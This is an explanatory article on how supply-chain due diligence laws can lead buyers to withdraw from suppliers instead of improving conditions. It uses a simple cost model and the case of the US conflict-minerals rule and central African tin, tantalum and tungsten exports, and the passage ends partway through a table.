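# When supply-chain due diligence rules make buyers leave instead of improving conditions

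## What due diligence rules require, and why a buyer may leave

Supply-chain due diligence is the work a company does to find out whether its suppliers, or sometimes its customers, are harming people, and to do something about it. The harm may be forced labour in a factory, or a mine whose profits pay an armed group. For a long time companies did this work voluntarily or not at all. In 2010 the United States made part of it compulsory for minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo and its neighbours. *No Blood in my Mobile* (Moreau-Kastler, 2026) calls this the world's first mandatory supply-chain due diligence policy. France, Germany and the European Union have since passed similar laws, and Moreau-Kastler counts at least ten more in force. Such laws, called due diligence mandates, legally require a company to look for, report or address harm in its supply chain or among its customers.

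A company that finds a risk of abuse at a supplier can spend money on reducing it or buy from somebody else. Either choice gives the company a clean record, but a miner who has lost the main buyer in the district is poorer and may be no safer. Whether a mandate does any good depends largely on which choice companies make. Companies that buy computing hardware for AI or data labelling (human work that sorts, describes or rates the data used to train and test AI) face the same choice, as do companies that sell AI to customers who might misuse it.

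### What a company has to do

Most mandates borrow their outline from two international standards that do not bind companies by themselves. The United Nations published its *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* in 2011. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, followed in 2018 with its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct*. The UN principles set out four steps:

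- Identify the harm. The company looks for actual and possible abuses in its own operations and among its business partners, and consults the people at risk. A company with too many suppliers to check starts where severe abuse is most likely.
- Prevent or reduce it. A company that causes harm has to stop. If the harm is a supplier's doing, the company uses its leverage, meaning its ability to change what the supplier does.
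- Track the results, with indicators and with feedback from the people affected.
- Report on what it did, in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the response was adequate.

The OECD adds two steps. Before the others, the company builds the commitment into its policies and management, and after them it provides a remedy for harm it caused or contributed to.

The OECD notes that many companies use "risk" to mean dangers to themselves, such as a lawsuit or a bad headline, while its own guidance uses the word for dangers to people, the environment and society. A law with penalties links the two, because a buyer can be penalized for harm to workers. But the buyer can remove its own risk without reducing the workers' risk. So it matters to reserve the word "improvement" for a measured gain for the people the rule is meant to protect, rather than tidier supplier records.

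### Four kinds of rule

A disclosure duty requires a company to investigate its supply chain and publish what it finds. Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 minerals rule, is a duty of this kind. It penalizes false or careless reporting but not the purchase of minerals that finance armed groups, and it relies on campaigners and customers to put pressure on companies that buy them. A company that buys nothing from the region it covers has very little to disclose.

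A duty to act also obliges the company to prevent or reduce the harm it finds. The European Union adopted such a duty in 2024 through the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, then narrowed it with *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026). According to CSR in Deutschland's *Omnibus 1 directive comes into force*, a notice on a German government website, the duty now covers EU companies with at least 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover. The maximum fine for a company just over the turnover threshold is therefore about €45 million. The duties apply from 26 July 2029, according to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026).

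An import ban is enforced at the border. Under the US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021, customs officers presume that any goods from China's Xinjiang region were made with forced labour, and keep them out unless the importer proves otherwise. The importer must therefore trace its goods in detail, but it doesn't have to do anything for the workers, and moving its orders elsewhere is close to what legislators intended.

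A downstream due diligence duty requires a company to check its customers, so the company that may leave is the seller. Banks have long had to establish who their customers are and watch for money laundering. The OECD says companies can build on such "know your counterparty" checks, but regards its own due diligence process as broader. A bank can drop a whole class of customers instead of assessing each one, a practice bankers call de-risking.

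### Telling withdrawal from other departures

Withdrawal here means that a company decides to stop buying from or selling to a region, supplier or customer because of the risk or cost of due diligence checks. When enough buyers withdraw from a region at once, the result can be a de facto boycott, in which purchases collapse although no law has ordered it.

Trade figures alone do not show whether buyers have withdrawn, because exports from a region under scrutiny can fall for other reasons. Demand may drop, as when electronics makers sell fewer phones and so buy less tantalum from every region. A government may also close the mines or ban the trade, which reduces exports whatever buyers would have chosen.

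Some departures are also justified, for example when a buyer has tried and failed to stop an abuse. Under the United Nations principles, a company that lacks leverage and cannot gain more should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm its leaving might do. The OECD treats disengagement as a last resort for when attempts to fix a severe harm have failed, there is no reasonable prospect of change, or the damage cannot be remedied. Customs data cannot distinguish a buyer that left after three years of trying from one that left on the day the law passed.

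To estimate a rule's effect, researchers mostly use difference-in-differences, which *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) describes as the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. Suppose a region covered by a new rule exported 100 tonnes of tin before the rule and 40 after, while a similar region outside it went from 100 to 80 over the same years. The covered region lost 60 tonnes and the other lost 20, so the estimated effect of the rule is a loss of 40. This works only if exports from the two regions would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can test this "parallel trends" assumption directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule. The method also requires that nobody reacted before the rule began, and that the rule did not affect the comparison region. Buyers'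 withdrawal tends to violate that last condition. If buyers who left the covered region moved 10 tonnes of orders to the other one, it would have ended at 70 without them, and the true effect was a loss of 30. The estimate can also depend on how the data are weighted. In the paper's example on US health insurance, the estimate is a rise of 0.1 deaths per 100,000 adults when every county counts equally, and a fall of 2.6 when counties are weighted by population.

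### When a buyer stays, improves or leaves

Difference-in-differences can show that buyers left, but not why they preferred leaving to fixing the problem. A small model helps explain that choice. It is an illustration with invented numbers and isn't taken from any study.

A buyer purchases from a supplier where abuse is likely, and a new mandate applies. It has three options:

- Stay and change nothing. The buyer pays for the checks, *c*. With probability *p*₀ the abuse comes to light, and the buyer then pays a penalty *L*, which includes fines, legal claims and lost customers. The expected cost is *c* + *p*₀*L*.
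- Stay and improve conditions. The buyer pays for the checks and also pays *i* to fix the problem, which lowers the probability of exposure to *p*₁. The expected cost is *c* + *i* + *p*₁*L*.
- Leave. The buyer pays its exit cost, *E*: the price advantage it gives up plus the expense of switching.

The buyer takes the cheapest of the three. It leaves when even the cheaper way of staying costs more than *E*.

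Let *c* = 10, *i* = 40, *p*₀ = 0.5 and *p*₁ = 0.1, with money in thousands of dollars a year. Changing nothing then costs 10 + 0.5*L*, and improving conditions costs 50 + 0.1*L*. Both cost 60 when *L* = 100. Improving conditions costs less only when *L* is above 100, because the buyer must spend a fixed 40 to lower the chance of paying *L*.

A buyer whose cost of leaving is *E* = 100 stays and changes nothing while *L* is below 100. Once *L* passes 100, the fix is cheaper than staying without changes, so the buyer improves conditions. At *L* = 500, the fix costs 50 + 50 = 100, the same as leaving, and above that the buyer leaves.

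Another buyer might have *E* = 55, perhaps because a supplier in another country charges nearly the same price. When *L* reaches 90, changing nothing costs this buyer 55 and improving conditions would cost 59, so it leaves. No value of *L* would have led it to improve conditions. If a regulator raised *L* from 50 to 200 hoping to get the problem fixed, the buyer would leave instead.

| Exit cost *E* | Stays, changes nothing | Stays, improves conditions | Leaves |
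|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | *L* below 90 | never | *L* above 90 |
| 85 | *L* below 100 | *L* from 100 to 350 | *L* above 350 |
| 100 | *L* below 100 | *L* from 100 to 500 | *L* above 500 |

There is a range in which the buyer improves conditions only if *E* is greater than *c* + *p*₀*i*/(*p*₀ − *p*₁), which is 60 with these numbers. If *E* is lower, the buyer leaves before the fix becomes worthwhile.

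The row for *E* = 85 shows what a law can do about this. Suppose the buyer's exit cost is 55 and the law adds duties costing 30 for anyone who leaves, such as giving notice and helping those harmed by the exit (part of what lawyers call responsible disengagement). The exit cost rises to 85, which creates a range of improvement from 100 to 350 where there was none. The added cost has to be large enough, because duties costing 4 would raise *E* to 59 and only delay the buyer's departure slightly.

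Leaving a supplier can be costly even when the law doesn't add to the cost. Under the United Nations principles, a relationship is "crucial" if the supplier provides something essential that the company cannot reasonably get elsewhere. The cost of leaving can vary widely within a single region, as Central African minerals show. Between 2006 and 2009, by Moreau-Kastler's figures, the countries that the US rule later covered supplied 34% of the world's tantalum but only 3.6% of its tin and 2.9% of its tungsten. Some companies responded to the rule by buying only from other countries. The main obstacle to doing so was that substitute minerals were more expensive, scarcer (especially tantalum) or of different quality. The model implies that tin and tungsten buyers should have found it easier to leave, unless the region's lower prices were worth a lot to them.

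Regulators do not fully control *L*. In *The Costs and Benefits of Supply Chain Liability*, König (2024) argues that public outrage over an abuse will often cost a company many times more than the damage done to the victims, giving it a strong incentive not to acknowledge responsibility. A well-known brand could therefore be in the range where it prefers to leave even before a court has fined anyone. König also expects some companies to pull out of regions where monitoring is difficult and costly, which corresponds to a high *c* in the model. Spending on checks does not by itself help workers, and it makes both ways of staying more expensive. With *E* = 85, raising *c* from 10 to 30 shrinks the range of *L* in which the buyer improves conditions from 100–350 to 100–150, and at *c* = 35 the range disappears.

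The US securities regulator predicted that *c* for its minerals rule would be between $34,000 and $101,000 a year per company after the initial outlay. Moreau-Kastler compared regulated companies with others in the same industry, and puts the actual increase at 2.8% of administrative costs, or about $30,120 a year, for an average company that filed a full report. The percentage is safer to use than the dollar figure, which looks too low, perhaps by a wide margin. The dollar figure is based on average administrative costs of about $1.08 million, but the regulated companies had average sales of more than $5 billion, and companies of that size spend far more than a million dollars on administration.

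The European Union's 2026 amendments deliberately reduce *c*. Companies now begin with a "scoping" exercise based on reasonably available information, and may ask business partners with fewer than 5,000 employees for more information only as a last resort, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026). Cheaper checks give buyers one less reason to leave, but may also uncover fewer problems.

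A buyer's choice also depends on whether it still pays the full penalty if something goes wrong after it has done its part. Koenig (2025), in *An economic analysis of supply chain liability*, proposes that a company be strictly liable for harm by its subsidiaries, which it controls, but liable for harm by independent suppliers only if it has breached a duty of supervision or control. In an extreme version of this rule in the model, a buyer that pays for the fix owes nothing if abuse later comes to light, so improving conditions costs a flat 50 whatever the size of *L*. The buyer with *E* = 55, which never improves conditions without this defence, now does so at every penalty above 80 and never leaves. Real defences are weaker. Under the United Nations principles, companies should not assume that due diligence will fully absolve them, and customers may be angry even when a company has a legal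 defence.

### What the model leaves out

The model has one buyer and one supplier, but most factories have many customers. Even big brands such as H&M and Primark may take only 5% of a factory's production, according to an undated briefing, *UNGPs Appropriate action and the use of leverage*. A brand with so small a share has little leverage. If it pays for the whole fix, the other customers get the lower risk of exposure for free, so each would rather wait for another to pay. Buyers who share the cost are in a much better position. If two buyers split the cost of 40, each pays 20, and a buyer with *E* = 55 improves conditions for any *L* between 50 and 250. The OECD encourages companies to pool their leverage in this way but warns them to mind competition law.

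Checking is also wasteful when buyers share suppliers, since twenty buyers may send twenty auditors to the same factory. In *Supply Chain Due Diligence Risk Assessment for the EU*, Hurt, Ledebur and colleagues (2023) built a network model from business statistics on 30 million EU firms. They concluded that rules requiring each buyer to monitor each of its suppliers are likely to be ineffective because so much of the checking is redundant. They suggest that regulators focus on monitoring individual suppliers instead. In the stay-or-leave model, that would spread *c* across all of a supplier's buyers.

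Collective reputation is a more serious omission, because it can leave a firm exposed to blame even after it fixes a problem. *Collective Reputation in Trade* (Bai, Gazze and Wang, 2019) studies the 2008 contamination scandal among Chinese dairy producers. Export revenue at the contaminated firms fell by 84% relative to the national industrial trend. The spillover onto firms with clean products was 64% as large as this direct effect, and firms that government inspectors had cleared did no better than those that nobody had inspected. The damage was smaller in countries where people had better information about who was involved. Dairy customers were afraid for their own health, so the spillover from a labour scandal may well be weaker. But if it is strong enough that the fix lowers the probability of paying *L* only from 0.5 to 0.4, the fix pays for itself only when *L* passes 400, at which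 point staying costs 210. A buyer with *E* = 100 would already have left when *L* passed 180, without improving anything.

The model also leaves out what happens to the supplier after the buyer leaves. Another company that cares less about conditions may take over the orders or the factory itself. Davies (2023) argues in *Corporate Liability for Wrongdoing within (Foreign) Subsidiaries* that a European parent company, fearing for its reputation, may sell a troubled business to a competitor outside the EU rules. Davies expects EU companies to reduce their activities as a result, with no increase in compliance. This argument is based on incentives rather than measurements, and it assumes there is a willing buyer outside the rules. Where the same law covers every large customer, a supplier will find it harder to replace a buyer that leaves, and so has more reason to change.

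The remaining gap is that the exit cost, *E*, includes only what the buyer loses by leaving. It leaves out workers' lost wages, the debts they can no longer pay, and the harm to a town that depended on one mine, although the United Nations and the OECD both tell companies to weigh such consequences before they leave. A buyer with an exit cost of 55 leaves at the same penalty whether the supplier's workers lose 5 or 5,000.

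## The US conflict-minerals rule and the fall in central African exports

The longest record of how buyers react to a due diligence mandate comes from central Africa's mines. According to Moreau-Kastler's figures, the volume of tin, tantalum and tungsten exported from Congo and its neighbours fell to 60% of its 2009 level in 2011 and did not recover until 2017. The Congolese government caused part of the fall by closing mines for six months. Departing buyers probably caused a larger part. The most important buyer left in response to the US rule more than a year before regulators published it.

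Tin, tantalum and tungsten are together called 3T, or 3TG with gold. Electronics makers use tin for solder and tantalum for capacitors, and toolmakers put tungsten in drill bits. Most 3T mining in the region is artisanal, meaning people dig by hand or with simple tools. Armed groups have long taxed or controlled many of the mines.

### What Section 1502 requires of a company

Section 1502 applies to companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. A company goes through up to three steps, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the US Congress's auditors:

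1. It determines whether it makes products, or has others make them, in which one of the four minerals is necessary to how the product works or how it is produced. If not, it has nothing to report.
2. It makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry" and files a short form with the result. If it has no reason to believe that the minerals came from the covered countries, it can stop.
3. Otherwise it investigates the source and chain of custody of the minerals, and whether they benefited armed groups. If it still cannot rule the covered countries out, it files a longer conflict minerals report.

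The covered countries are the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) and the nine that border it: Rwanda, Uganda, Burundi, Tanzania, Zambia, Angola, South Sudan, the Central African Republic and the Republic of the Congo. Congress included all of the DRC's neighbours so that traders could not carry ore over a border and relabel it. A company therefore has to rule out all ten countries before it can stop at the second step, even though some of their mines are not controlled by any armed group. Seay (2012), in *What's Wrong with Dodd-Frank 1502?*, notes that the mines of central Katanga, in the south-east of the DRC, were free of violence.

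A company that keeps buying from the region and finds a conflict-free mine still has to trace its ore and file the longer report. Since 2014 it has also needed an independent audit, but only if it wants to call its products "DRC conflict free".

Few of these companies buy ore themselves. The region has almost no refineries, and most of its ore goes to smelters in South and East Asia. The smelters sell metal to component makers, which sell to the brands. Of the 1,621 companies that filed under the rule, 1,262 could not rule out that their minerals came from the covered countries, and 739 of those gave details of the smelters and refiners in their supply chains. Between 30% and 39% of the suppliers they named were in China, depending on the metal, and 9% to 12% were in the United States. The rule therefore affects a mine only if a brand puts pressure on a smelter that the SEC doesn't regulate.

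The SEC cannot punish a company for buying from a mine that pays an armed group, so the pressure on companies comes mostly from publicity. In 2010 the Enough Project, a campaign group, was already ranking electronics companies on their conflict-minerals record, and Hewlett-Packard and Intel were among those it praised. In 2014 the Obama administration added the threat of sanctions on those who support armed groups through illicit trade in Congo's natural resources.

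It is less clear that customers punished companies. Moreau-Kastler finds that regulated companies' sales fell by about 3% compared with others in their industry. But sales fell by 4.6% among companies that had ruled out the region and 2.6% among those that had not, a difference that could easily be chance. If shoppers had been avoiding conflict minerals, the companies that had ruled out the region should have done better. Companies may have been reacting more to the fear of a scandal than to lost sales.

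### Buyers left before there was a rule

Congress passed the law in July 2010 and gave the SEC 270 days, until April 2011, to write the detailed rule. The SEC published it in August 2012, so for the first two years buyers knew that a duty was coming but not what they would have to do. Companies filed their first reports, which covered 2013, by 2 June 2014, according to *The Conflict Minerals Rule*, a briefing by the law firm Hunton.

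The cost of complying with the rule was hard to predict. The SEC first estimated it at $71.2 million for the whole economy. A Tulane University study put it at $7.93 billion because it included the cost to suppliers of tracing minerals back to the mine. By 2012, the SEC had raised its own estimate of the initial cost to between $3 billion and $4 billion.

The Congolese government acted first. In September 2010 President Joseph Kabila banned mining in North Kivu, South Kivu and Maniema, the eastern provinces at the centre of the 3T trade. The government lifted the ban in March 2011.

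Within weeks, buyers imposed their own restrictions. The Electronic Industry Citizenship Coalition had created a scheme that required smelters to show that their ore was conflict-free. Most companies were to rely on tags from ITRI, a tin industry organisation, whose tagging programme became known as ITSCI. The requirement took effect on 1 April 2011. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, could not guarantee that all its ore would carry a tag, so it stopped buying there.

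Seay reports that by May, North Kivu's tin exports had fallen by 90%. Only three of the 25 exporters in Goma, the provincial capital, were still operating, and they sold mainly to Chinese buyers. This de facto boycott required very few decisions by buyers. If a customer that buys 80% of exports leaves and nobody replaces it, exports fall by 80%, so this one smelter's withdrawal could account for most of the fall in tin exports.

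In the stay-or-leave model, the smelter was worse off than the buyer with *E* = 55, because it could not "stay and improve" at any price until enough mines had tags. If it stayed without tags, it would lose electronics customers, whereas it could replace the ore it gave up by leaving. Brands that wanted clean tin from Congo could not get it in April 2011, because the requirement for tags took effect before most of the tags were available.

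### How much of the fall belongs to the Congolese ban?

Callaway (2018) attributes the "so-called boycott" to Kabila's ban but accepts that confusion about the law led some companies to avoid the region. Callaway wrote the article, *Study Finds Reliance on Outdated Data Leads to Exaggeration of Negative Impacts*, for the Enough Project, which had campaigned for the law.

The timing suggests that the ban played the smaller part. It covered about four months of 2010 and a little over two months of 2011, but exports from the covered countries fell much further in 2011. Export volumes were at 90% of their 2009 level in 2010 and at 60% in 2011. If the ban caused the whole 10-point shortfall in 2010, or about 2.5 points a month, then at the same rate it would explain about 6 points of the 40-point shortfall in 2011. This estimate is crude, because traders may have kept 2010 exports up by shipping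 stocks, and mines take time to reopen. But even if the ban accounted for 15 points, it would leave most of the 2011 shortfall unexplained. A six-month ban also cannot easily explain why volumes stayed below the 2009 level for another five years.

Seay also blames the law for the ban, arguing that Kabila would never have imposed it otherwise. The evidence is mainly the timing, and Seay concedes that Kabila's reasons are unknown. Kabila faced an election in November 2011 and may have wanted to look active on security. The ban also allowed the Congolese army to take over mines that had been free of soldiers. If Seay is right, the law did more damage than the buyers' departure alone. But the ban was a government decision rather than a withdrawal by buyers, and a better-designed duty on buyers might not have prevented it.

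### Measuring the withdrawal

World prices for these metals moved a great deal after 2009, so a plain difference-in-differences comparison would be unreliable. Moreau-Kastler instead uses a triple difference, which compares 3T with other minerals from the covered countries, such as copper, cobalt and diamonds, and then makes the same comparison for the rest of the world. The estimate is the gap between the two comparisons.

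Suppose a covered country's 3T exports fall from 100 to 60 while its other mineral exports rise from 100 to 150. Had 3T exports kept pace, they would also be 150, so they are 60% below that level. If 3T and other mineral exports grow equally fast elsewhere, the estimated effect of the law is a 60% fall, although 3T exports actually fell by 40%. The method removes the effect of anything that changes 3T exports equally everywhere, such as a slump in phone sales, and anything that changes all of a country's mineral exports equally. It assumes that without the law, 3T exports would have changed relative to other mineral exports by the same proportion in covered countries as elsewhere.

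The data cover the value of trade from 152 countries to 211 destinations between 2006 and 2017. They leave out gold, because Switzerland dominated that trade and did not fully report it before 2012. These are the main results:

- 3T exports from the covered countries fell by 76.5% to destinations other than legal havens, the opaque jurisdictions through which traders can hide where goods come from. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 37% to 91%.
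- Exports to all destinations together fell by about 58%, but the result is not statistically significant. The interval runs from a fall of 86% to a rise of 24%, because destinations differed so much.
- 3T exports from other producers rose by 22%.
- Exports to the United States fell by 64%, and many other importers show a similar drop, including Japan, China and Indonesia, where many of the regulated companies' smelters are.

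The 76.5% figure is a relative fall in the value of exports to one group of destinations, though it is often quoted as the region's total loss. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin (2025), in *Supply Chain Due Diligence*, a policy note on an earlier version of the research, say at one point that exports from the region "collapsed by 76%". The covered countries' exports of other metals grew steadily after 2010, and part of the gap comes from that growth. The 40% fall in volume by 2011 is a better guide to how much less ore was leaving the region.

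Copper and cobalt are also imperfect comparison minerals. Seay places Congo's deposits of both in Katanga, far from the Kivus, where much of the 3T is. Kabila's ban applied to the Kivus and Maniema but not Katanga, and much of the fighting in 2012 and 2013, when the M23 rebels captured and then lost Goma, was also outside Katanga. Events like these reduce 3T exports but not copper exports, so the triple difference attributes their effects to the US law. Moreau-Kastler's estimates for two-year periods ease this concern a little. They show no sign of a fall between 2006 and 2009, but a significant fall in every period from 2010 to 2017, including years long after the ban had ended and M23 had been beaten. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the pattern would be hard to explain if buyers had not left.

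The number of companies that left is unknown. The supplier lists begin with the first filings, and supply chains had already adjusted by then, so there is no earlier list for comparison.

### Why the region was easy to leave

The region supplied about a third of the world's tantalum, but under 4% each of its tin and tungsten. To replace all the region's output, producers elsewhere would have had to raise theirs by 52% for tantalum, 3.7% for tin and 3.0% for tungsten. The region's tin and tungsten were cheaper than other producers', so a tin buyer who left had to pay more but didn't have to worry about running out.

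Tantalum buyers had more trouble than buyers of tin or tungsten. US import prices for products containing tantalum rose by 9.2% relative to products containing other metals, and the study reports no such rise for tin or tungsten. Tantalum buyers also seem to have come back or been replaced, since by 2017 Africa's Great Lakes region was producing around half of the world's tantalum, a larger share than before the law. The stay-or-leave model predicts this for a metal with a high exit cost, but this is only one metal in one region.

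The cost of the checks was probably not what drove large companies away. Moreau-Kastler estimates that an average company that filed a full report spent $30,120 a year, which is likely too low, as explained earlier. The estimate rises to about $70,000 for companies that named their smelters. Even ten times that amount would be only 0.014% of sales for a company with sales of $5 billion. The extra costs also appear only around 2014, three years after the Malaysian smelter left. Companies' fear of exposure, which led them to demand tags from their suppliers, fits the timing much better.

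Buyers' departure also made the region's ore more attractive to those who remained. World prices of tantalum and tungsten doubled or tripled after 2010, while local prices fell sharply. The region produced too little tungsten for the law to be the main reason its world price rose. As the gap between world and local prices widened, buyers who stayed away gave up a bigger discount, and smuggling ore out became more profitable.

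### Legal havens

Moreau-Kastler scores 191 territories on how opaque their laws are and counts the most opaque quarter as legal havens. These places offer financial secrecy, companies with hidden owners, weak domestic oversight and little cooperation with foreign investigators. In 2013, for example, United Nations investigators identified King Wood, a trader in Congolese tantalum ore whose headquarters was a letterbox company in Hong Kong, but could not find out who owned King Wood or who bought from it. In Dubai, the recorded origin of a metal is the last country it passed through.

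The share of the covered countries' 3T exports going to legal havens rose from about 41% before 2010 to an average of 56% afterwards. US imports of 3T from the havens roughly doubled relative to the comparison trade, and the havens' exports also shifted towards countries with many smelters that supply US companies. Some of the ore that US companies were trying to avoid probably still reached them through the havens, with its origin obscured.

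About 18% of the fall in exports to ordinary destinations was diversion of this kind, according to Moreau-Kastler. If those exports would have been 100 without the law, they were 23.5 with it. A separate simulation of world trade suggests that 36.8% of what would have gone to ordinary destinations under the law went to havens instead. Without this diversion, ordinary destinations would have received 23.5 ÷ (1 − 0.368), or about 37.2. Diversion therefore explains 13.7 points of the 76.5-point fall, or 18%. The share was 24% in the 2025 policy note, so the figure depends a good deal on the version of the model.

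Not all of this trade was evasion. The increase in exports to havens went to Switzerland, Luxembourg, Liechtenstein and Malaysia, which have metal industries of their own. Exports to trading hubs such as Hong Kong and Dubai fell, much as they did to the United States. The smelter that left in 2011 is based in Malaysia. If a Malaysian smelter later began checking its suppliers and bought tagged ore from approved mines, the trade data would count that as a shift towards a legal haven, just as they would if the smelter were hiding its suppliers.

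### What the miners lost

In Moreau-Kastler's simulation, prices at the mine fall by 16.45%, and would fall by 18.9% if there were no havens through which trade could avoid the rule. Both figures are model outputs measured relative to Japan's prices, not prices recorded at mines. The simulation also holds total trade volume fixed, so it would miss much of the damage when a buyer leaves and is not replaced.

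Seay describes that damage using press reports and accounts from local activists and officials. Mining was the only paid work in most mining communities. Families stopped paying school fees and went without medical treatment, and shopkeepers, hairdressers and seamstresses lost customers. Some towns had used ore as money, and a teaspoon of tantalum ore might pay for schooling. Remote areas such as Shabunda and Walikale had depended on the planes that collected ore to bring in fuel, salt and candles. When the planes stopped coming, even people with money could not buy these things. Many miners moved to gold, which is easier to smuggle.

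An earlier bill in Congress would have provided help for mining communities, but Section 1502 did not. Seay recommended immediate aid to miners' families and a rule phased in over three years with annual targets.

The best-known figure in Seay's paper, that the law may have harmed up to 12 million people, is also the weakest. Local activists estimated that between one and two million people had lost work in mining and related jobs, and Seay multiplied this by five or six dependants each. Seay says in a footnote that the estimates are extremely difficult to verify and that no survey had produced anything better. The paper's summary gives a range from "tens of thousands" up to two million, so the top could be a hundred times the bottom. The estimate also doesn't separate the effects of Kabila's ban from those of the buyers' departure, or subtract the miners who found work in gold. The paper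 is good evidence that many people lost their income, and of how they lost it, but it doesn't establish how many.

### The return of exports

Koch, then the Dutch government's special envoy for natural resources, and the social scientist Kinsbergen compared what different groups said about the boycott with what was happening in Congo (*Exaggerating unintended effects?*, 2018). They found that its ill effects were declining while the dominant account of them stayed the same. They think critics of the law went on describing conditions as they were in 2011 for too long. Companies that stood to gain from deregulation were especially likely to leave out the improvement, whereas campaign groups and investors updated their accounts. Two influential papers from 2017, on violence and infant deaths, used data that ended in 2012, but people cited them as evidence that the boycott was still going on.

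There is good evidence that exports recovered. According to Callaway, North Kivu exported record amounts of tin and tantalum in 2016, and by December 2017 official teams had validated 495 Congolese mines as conflict-free. The Enough Project had an interest in reporting this, but Moreau-Kastler's trade data also show that regional volumes had returned to their old level by 2017.

But the recovery in exports shows only that the boycott ended. Data from 2010 to 2012 are the right ones for measuring its effects while it lasted. If export volumes had climbed in a straight line from 60% of the 2009 level in 2011 to 100% in 2017, the shortfalls from 2010 to 2016 would add up to one and a half years of exports at the 2009 rate. A miner's child taken out of school in 2011 did not get those years of schooling back when exports recovered. Export records also don't show whether the same people were mining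 in 2016, or what they earned.

Conflict-free certification gave buyers a way to return. Programmes such as ITSCI tried to create closed supply lines from approved mines to certified smelters, so that a smelter could buy from Congo and still give its customers documents showing that the minerals were conflict-free. In the model's terms, these programmes made it possible for buyers to stay and improve conditions, and spread the cost among many of them. It is unclear how much of the recovery the programmes caused, because some buyers would have returned anyway when tantalum was scarce.

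Tagging also depends on the honesty of the people who attach the tags. Seay warned in 2012 that almost every border guard and customs officer in the region would take a bribe, and expected smugglers to learn to fake certification soon. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness published *The ITSCI Laundromat*, an investigation that Moreau-Kastler cites among case studies of evasion. GAO reports that in December 2023 United Nations investigators were still finding that the official supply chain contained ore from mines taxed by armed groups. An estimated 62% of companies that carried out full due diligence for their 2023 filings could not determine where their minerals came from.

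### The rule is still in force

The Trump administration made the rule much weaker but did not repeal mandatory reporting in 2017. Several accounts wrongly say that the rule ended or lapsed that year. Moreau-Kastler, for example, writes that the administration repealed mandatory reporting.

The confusion goes back to a lawsuit in which a federal appeals court upheld most of the rule in 2014 but struck down the requirement that companies declare that their products had "not been found to be DRC conflict free". The court held that this requirement violated companies' right to free speech, and it confirmed this in August 2015. On 3 April 2017 a lower court entered final judgment and sent the rule back to the SEC, according to a legal notice on JD Supra.

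Four days later the SEC's staff issued a statement on enforcing the rule. Morrison (2017), in *Corp Fin Posts Update on Conflict Minerals Disclosure Compliance/Enforcement*, reprints it and calls it a "partial non-enforcement policy". The staff said they would not recommend action against companies that reported only on their country-of-origin inquiry and left out the due diligence that the third step requires. Companies still had to file the basic form by 31 May 2017, as the law firm Lowenstein told its clients. The SEC had not amended the rule, though people mistake the staff's statement for a repeal.

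The statement doesn't bind the SEC's commissioners, who can still take action against a company that skips the third step. The SEC's chair confirmed in 2018 that staff statements create no enforceable rights. SEC staff have told GAO that the guidance is temporary but stays in place until the commission reviews the rule. In June 2024 that review was on the commission's long-term agenda, with no action likely within a year. In 2023, 1,017 companies filed reports, the first annual increase since 2014. Companies must still ask where their minerals come from, but SEC staff have said they will not enforce the duty to investigate further.

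The rule was still in force in June 2026, when two senior Republicans in the House of Representatives, French Hill and Bill Huizenga, asked President Trump to let the SEC lift or overhaul it. The law allows the president to waive or revise the requirements on national security grounds. They argued that the rule had weakened American access to critical minerals and let China expand its influence in Central Africa, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill, Huizenga call on Trump to help reinforce U.S. access* (2026). Chinese buyers were already the main customers of Goma's three remaining exporters in 2011.

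## What the Congo studies found about violence and infant deaths

The campaigners behind Section 1502 wanted to deprive armed groups of money. Exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten (the 3T minerals) fell, but no study has found that violence in eastern Congo also fell. Several teams of economists found more violence in gold-mining areas after the law, and one found that more infants died in villages near the 3T mines that buyers had abandoned. Another team found that the law's passage had no clear effect on violence.

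### Why losing a mine can make an armed group more violent

Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, use an idea from the economist Mancur Olson to explain how a boycott could increase violence. A "roving bandit" takes everything a village has, because someone else may rob it next time. A "stationary bandit" settles in one place, takes a regular share and keeps rivals away, so people go on producing.

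Many armed groups at Congolese mines behaved like this before 2010, and their extortion was fairly predictable. The International Peace Information Service (IPIS), a Belgian research institute, found that armed groups or the Congolese army controlled or regularly visited about half the mines it mapped. At one mine, 12 soldiers charged each person 500 to 1,000 Congolese francs to enter. At Bisie, the largest tin mine in North Kivu, armed groups took about half of the miners' ore.

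In Reason's interview *Dodd-Frank and Death in the Congo*, Parker says that once buyers left, such a group could stay and tax a mine that now earned much less, fight another group for a gold mine, or rob villages. Gold was attractive because it is easy to smuggle and its local price fell less. Gold miners received 20–25% less than the normal price, while the Chinese companies still buying 3T ore paid up to 80% less than the world price.

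In an early draft of their article, Parker and Vadheim (2014) modeled an armed group's choice between taxing miners and looting them. In the model, *L* miners together dig √*L* units of ore, which sell at price *p*, and people can instead farm for a wage *w*. If the group charges each miner a tax *t*, miners keep arriving until mining pays no better than farming, which happens when *p*/√*L* − *t* = *w*. The group's income is *tL*, or *tp*²/(*w* + *t*)², which is highest when *t* = *w*. At that rate, the group takes half of what each miner earns, as at Bisie, and collects *p*²/(4*w*) in total. Looting brings in twice as much because it also takes the miners' half, but it leaves the mine unproductive in the next period.

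The group looks two periods ahead. Suppose it can collect 100 from a tin mine by taxing or 200 by looting, and could loot 40 from nearby farms. A gold mine would yield 150 in tax or 300 in loot, but another group holds it, and the tin group has a 25% chance of winning a battle for it. Both groups value income in the next period at 90% of income now. These numbers are invented, but the payoffs follow the model:

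| What the tin group does | Before the boycott | After the tin price halves |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes the mine, then loots it | 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 280 | 25 + 0.9 × 50 = 70 |
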